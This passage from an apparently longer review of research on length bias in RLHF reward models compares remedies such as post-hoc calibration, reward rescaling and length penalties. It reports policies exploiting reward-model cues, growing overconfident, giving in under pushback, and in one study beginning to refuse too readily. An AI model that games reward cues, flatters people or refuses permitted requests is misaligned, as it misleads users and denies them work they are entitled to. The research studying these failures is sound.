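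*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects a reward model's scores without retraining the model. The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length for a large set of answers, then subtracts from each answer's score the curve's value at that answer's length. This raised accuracy on the test set RewardBench by 2.9 percentage points on average across 33 reward models. However, the method assumes that true quality does not depend on length.

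Pooling answers to different questions distorts this correction too. If questions that call for long answers also get higher scores, the fitted curve rises with length, and subtracting it penalises the longer of two answers to the same question even where length did not affect their scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a test of this on five reward models, each scoring 64 answers to every question. On AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score across questions from 0.316 to 0.037, so by the usual measure it worked. The table gives the correlation among answers to the same question for AlpacaEval and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

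| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The correction helped the oldest reward model, which had a real length bias. It gave the newer ones a bias against length on AlpacaEval and a bias towards it on GSM8K. The GSM8K bias may arise because harder mathematics problems get both longer answers and lower scores. The correction mostly had only a small effect on the answers the reward models picked. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the share of the AllenAI model's picks that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

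A rival method did better in the same test. It finds and removes the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same question. The correlations on AlpacaEval moved towards zero for all five reward models, and the picked answers improved for four. Three of the five researchers who ran the comparison had also helped develop this method, so an independent test would be useful.

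Two further remedies date from 2025. In the bias-fitting method of Zhao, Cai and colleagues, a small model first learns how reward varies with length. The relation is seldom linear, as reward tends to climb steeply over the first hundred tokens or so and then flatten. The reward model is then trained with a penalty for following that curve. The second remedy, causal regularisation, sorts answers into groups by length and penalises the reward model for representing the groups differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that representing the groups alike is necessary for ignoring length but not sufficient. The groups could look alike overall even though lengthening any single answer would still change its score.

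If long answers are sometimes better, removing the whole effect of length discards useful information. One 2025 method in the same paper's survey therefore keeps ODIN's length score and learns how much weight to give it for each question. When an automated judge compared the method's answers with those from ordinary training, the method's answers won 37% of the time, lost 28% and tied the rest, although they were about an eighth shorter.

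### The same score with half the words

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtracting a penalty gives a model an easy way to cheat. A model that cannot readily improve its answers can always shorten them, and it earns the same bonus for brevity whether an answer is good or useless. In their experiments, subtracting a penalty reduced the reward for the task itself at every strength they tried. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

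new reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers several answers the model has just written to the same question, so answers to a hard question are not penalized for the length it requires. An answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being shorter, and one with a reward of 0.9 gains nine times as much as one with 0.1.

Li and colleagues set α by looking for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length still does better than the group as a whole. For chat they arrived at 0.00133, so an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the longer answer needs only about 0.001 more reward to break even. This small penalty can still influence training because the algorithm scores each answer by its distance from the group's average, relative to the group's spread. When all the answers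 earn almost the same reward, a tiny difference in length determines which ones the model learns to imitate.

They trained two Qwen3 models on questions from Arena users, using a current reward model to supply R. The table gives automated judges' scores on two sets of questions, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with average lengths in tokens in brackets. Only the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

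| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Ordinary training | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Rescaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Ordinary training | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Rescaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

Ordinary training doubled the length of the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard. With the rescaled reward, the model's score rose slightly more, and its answers were no longer than before training. This is the best recent evidence on premise 3, and it counts against the premise because, for this model and judge, the gain from training did not depend on longer answers. Such a small penalty was enough to prevent the growth that the extra thousand tokens must have added very little reward.

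It is less clear that multiplying the reward made the difference. With α this small, rescaling is almost the same as subtracting a very small penalty, at least among answers of similar quality. Choosing the strength carefully may have helped as much.

The scores also measure only an automated judge's preferences. The Arena-Hard judge could have rewarded length, so its finding that the short answers were as good is more convincing than a finding that they were worse would have been. But it could have been responding to a more confident tone or tidier formatting, and Li and colleagues did not measure either in the chat experiments. They also did not ask people which answers they preferred, or check the answers for factual errors.

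Their mathematics experiments avoid this weakness because the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 57.1% with ordinary training and 60.1% with rescaling. Rescaling also shortened its answers from 11,079 tokens to 7,923. Cutting length seems safe when the rest of the reward measures what the developer wants.

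### Shorter answers, more mistakes

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* used the same reward model as Li and colleagues' chat experiments but trained a smaller language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 1,000 open trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

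| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of ordinary answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answer given more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

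The last row gives the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly picked right answer than in a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

With the heavier penalty, the model got far more open questions wrong, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Neither change occurred when the model was trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused them. The lighter penalty had effects in the same direction, but they were too small to be sure of with four runs. The large drop in accuracy under the heavier penalty varied between runs, with a 95% confidence interval for final accuracy of 29% to 52%.

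The paper interprets this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and a model that has to save words can cut its hedges first. But the figures show a loss of knowledge more than a rise in confidence. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with the heavier one. Of the 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

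The experiment is also an odd test of a length penalty, because answers barely grew without one. Training capped them at 256 tokens, and they rose only from 192 tokens to 204. The heavier penalty pushed them well below their original length. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, by contrast, ordinary training roughly doubled the length of answers on Arena-Hard, and training with the rescaled reward prevented most or all of that growth. The two results are easy to reconcile, because Li and colleagues made a slight correction to a large bias, with no visible harm, while the harmful penalty was a heavy correction to a slight bias. The two studies also measured different things, so the rescaled Qwen models could have become more overconfident too.

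### When one cue grows as another shrinks

Pressure does not move from one cue to another automatically. *Reward Bias Substitution* works out a simple case in which the features of an answer follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Take two features, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations. Under the usual RLHF objective, the optimal model shifts the average confidence of its answers by

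(w_c + ρ × w_l) / β

where w_c and w_l are the rewards for one more unit of confidence and of length, β is the price of drift, and ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. The table applies this with β at 1 and each reward at 1, 0 or −1.

| Correlation in the starting model | Both rewarded | Only confidence rewarded | Only length penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
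| −0.5 (confident answers are shorter) | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (confident answers are longer) | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the rewards for length and confidence conflict because longer answers tend to be more hesitant. Removing the reward for length doubles the model's shift toward confidence. In the second row, removing it makes no difference to confidence, and in the third it reduces confidence. Correcting for length can therefore leave every other superficial cue as strong as before. If nothing else changes when length is removed, that does not prove length was the only cue.

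Hedging takes words, so the first row probably applies to confidence. But its last column suggests another explanation of the Llama experiment. In that case, penalising length raises confidence even when confidence isn't rewarded, because the model's short answers are its confident ones. Training the same model with the length penalty and no reward model would test this. If confidence rose and accuracy fell as much as they did in the Llama experiment, the penalty alone would explain both changes, without the reward model's higher scores for confident answers.

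If this account is right, a length penalty should affect flattery as it affects confidence. In an analysis of 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might make a model more agreeable. In the Llama experiment, however, the model abandoned correct answers under pushback 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% with the lighter penalty and 60% with the heavier one, which is no clear trend. This result neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, because giving in to pushback is not quite the same as taking someone's side, and the model already gave in often before training.

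### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers that other models have already written. They check that it still ranks the better answers first and that its scores no longer rise with length. During training, the language model writes new answers and shifts towards whatever now scores well. The errors that matter are therefore the ones the reward model makes on these new answers, which the test could not include.

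All three rows of the table use the same reward model, so the scores on any fixed set of answers are the same across rows, both before and after the correction. But the starting models differ, so confidence rises in one row, stays level in another and falls in the third. No statistic calculated from the fixed answers could tell these cases apart. The proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* constructs four such cases: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a shift to another cue and a correction that does harm by itself. Even a tester who knew the true quality of every answer in the set could not distinguish them.

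Researchers can test the corrected reward model by briefly training a language model against it, or by using it to pick the best of many answers. They can then measure the quality of the resulting answers, along with other features such as confidence, flattery and formatting. This can rule out a shift from length to another feature only if researchers measured that feature.

The paper applies this standard to 30 published remedies and finds that none meets it. With five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the paper's own re-tests. Three of the paper's researchers had helped develop one of those two. Twelve others, including ODIN, the bias-fitting method and causal regularisation, were reported to improve answers after training, but their studies did not track enough other features to rule out a shift. Studies of the remaining 13 did not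 isolate the remedy's effect on a trained model's answers. None of the studies of the 30 remedies measured how confident the trained model had become. Li and colleagues' chat results would also fall short, since they consist of scores and token counts. The survey shows how little researchers have checked, but it does not show how often remedies fail, because a remedy that has not met the standard may still work well.

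A few apparent shifts have turned up anyway. When one team applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three newer models, an automated judge's ratings of the answers still fell late in training, this time because the models had begun refusing too readily. Refusing is nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so the direction of a shift is hard to predict. Another group reweighted a reward model's training pairs in a way that gave less weight to those in which a long, helpful reply beat a short refusal. On one test, the model's accuracy at recognising good replies to harmless requests fell by 44 percentage points.

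### Reward models with many cues

The reward model in both 2026 experiments had other weaknesses to exploit. An independent audit rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's judgments. Of the 17 kinds of change, 10 raised the reward model's scores even though the stronger model judged them unfavorably. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. This supports the view that length is one of several easy cues, at least for reward models.

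When training stops rewarding length, the shift to other cues is much weaker evidence about the people who supply the ratings than about reward models. No rater is likely to have wanted triple spaces, so some of these cues must come from the way reward models learn. Similarly, when researchers stopped an image classifier from using one shortcut, it relied more on another, although nobody had judged the images by their general impression. One would therefore expect a trained model to shift from one cue to another whether or not hurried raters produced its data.

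Evidence that people use several cues has to come from studies of people. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text, and voters on Search Arena gave credit for irrelevant citations. Neither result shows that lack of time was the reason. The remedies for length bias don't show this either, because nobody has trained one reward model on hurried ratings and another on unhurried ratings of the same answers, then removed length from both. If premise 5 is right, the language model trained on the hurried ratings should have more cues left to exploit that are quick to judge.
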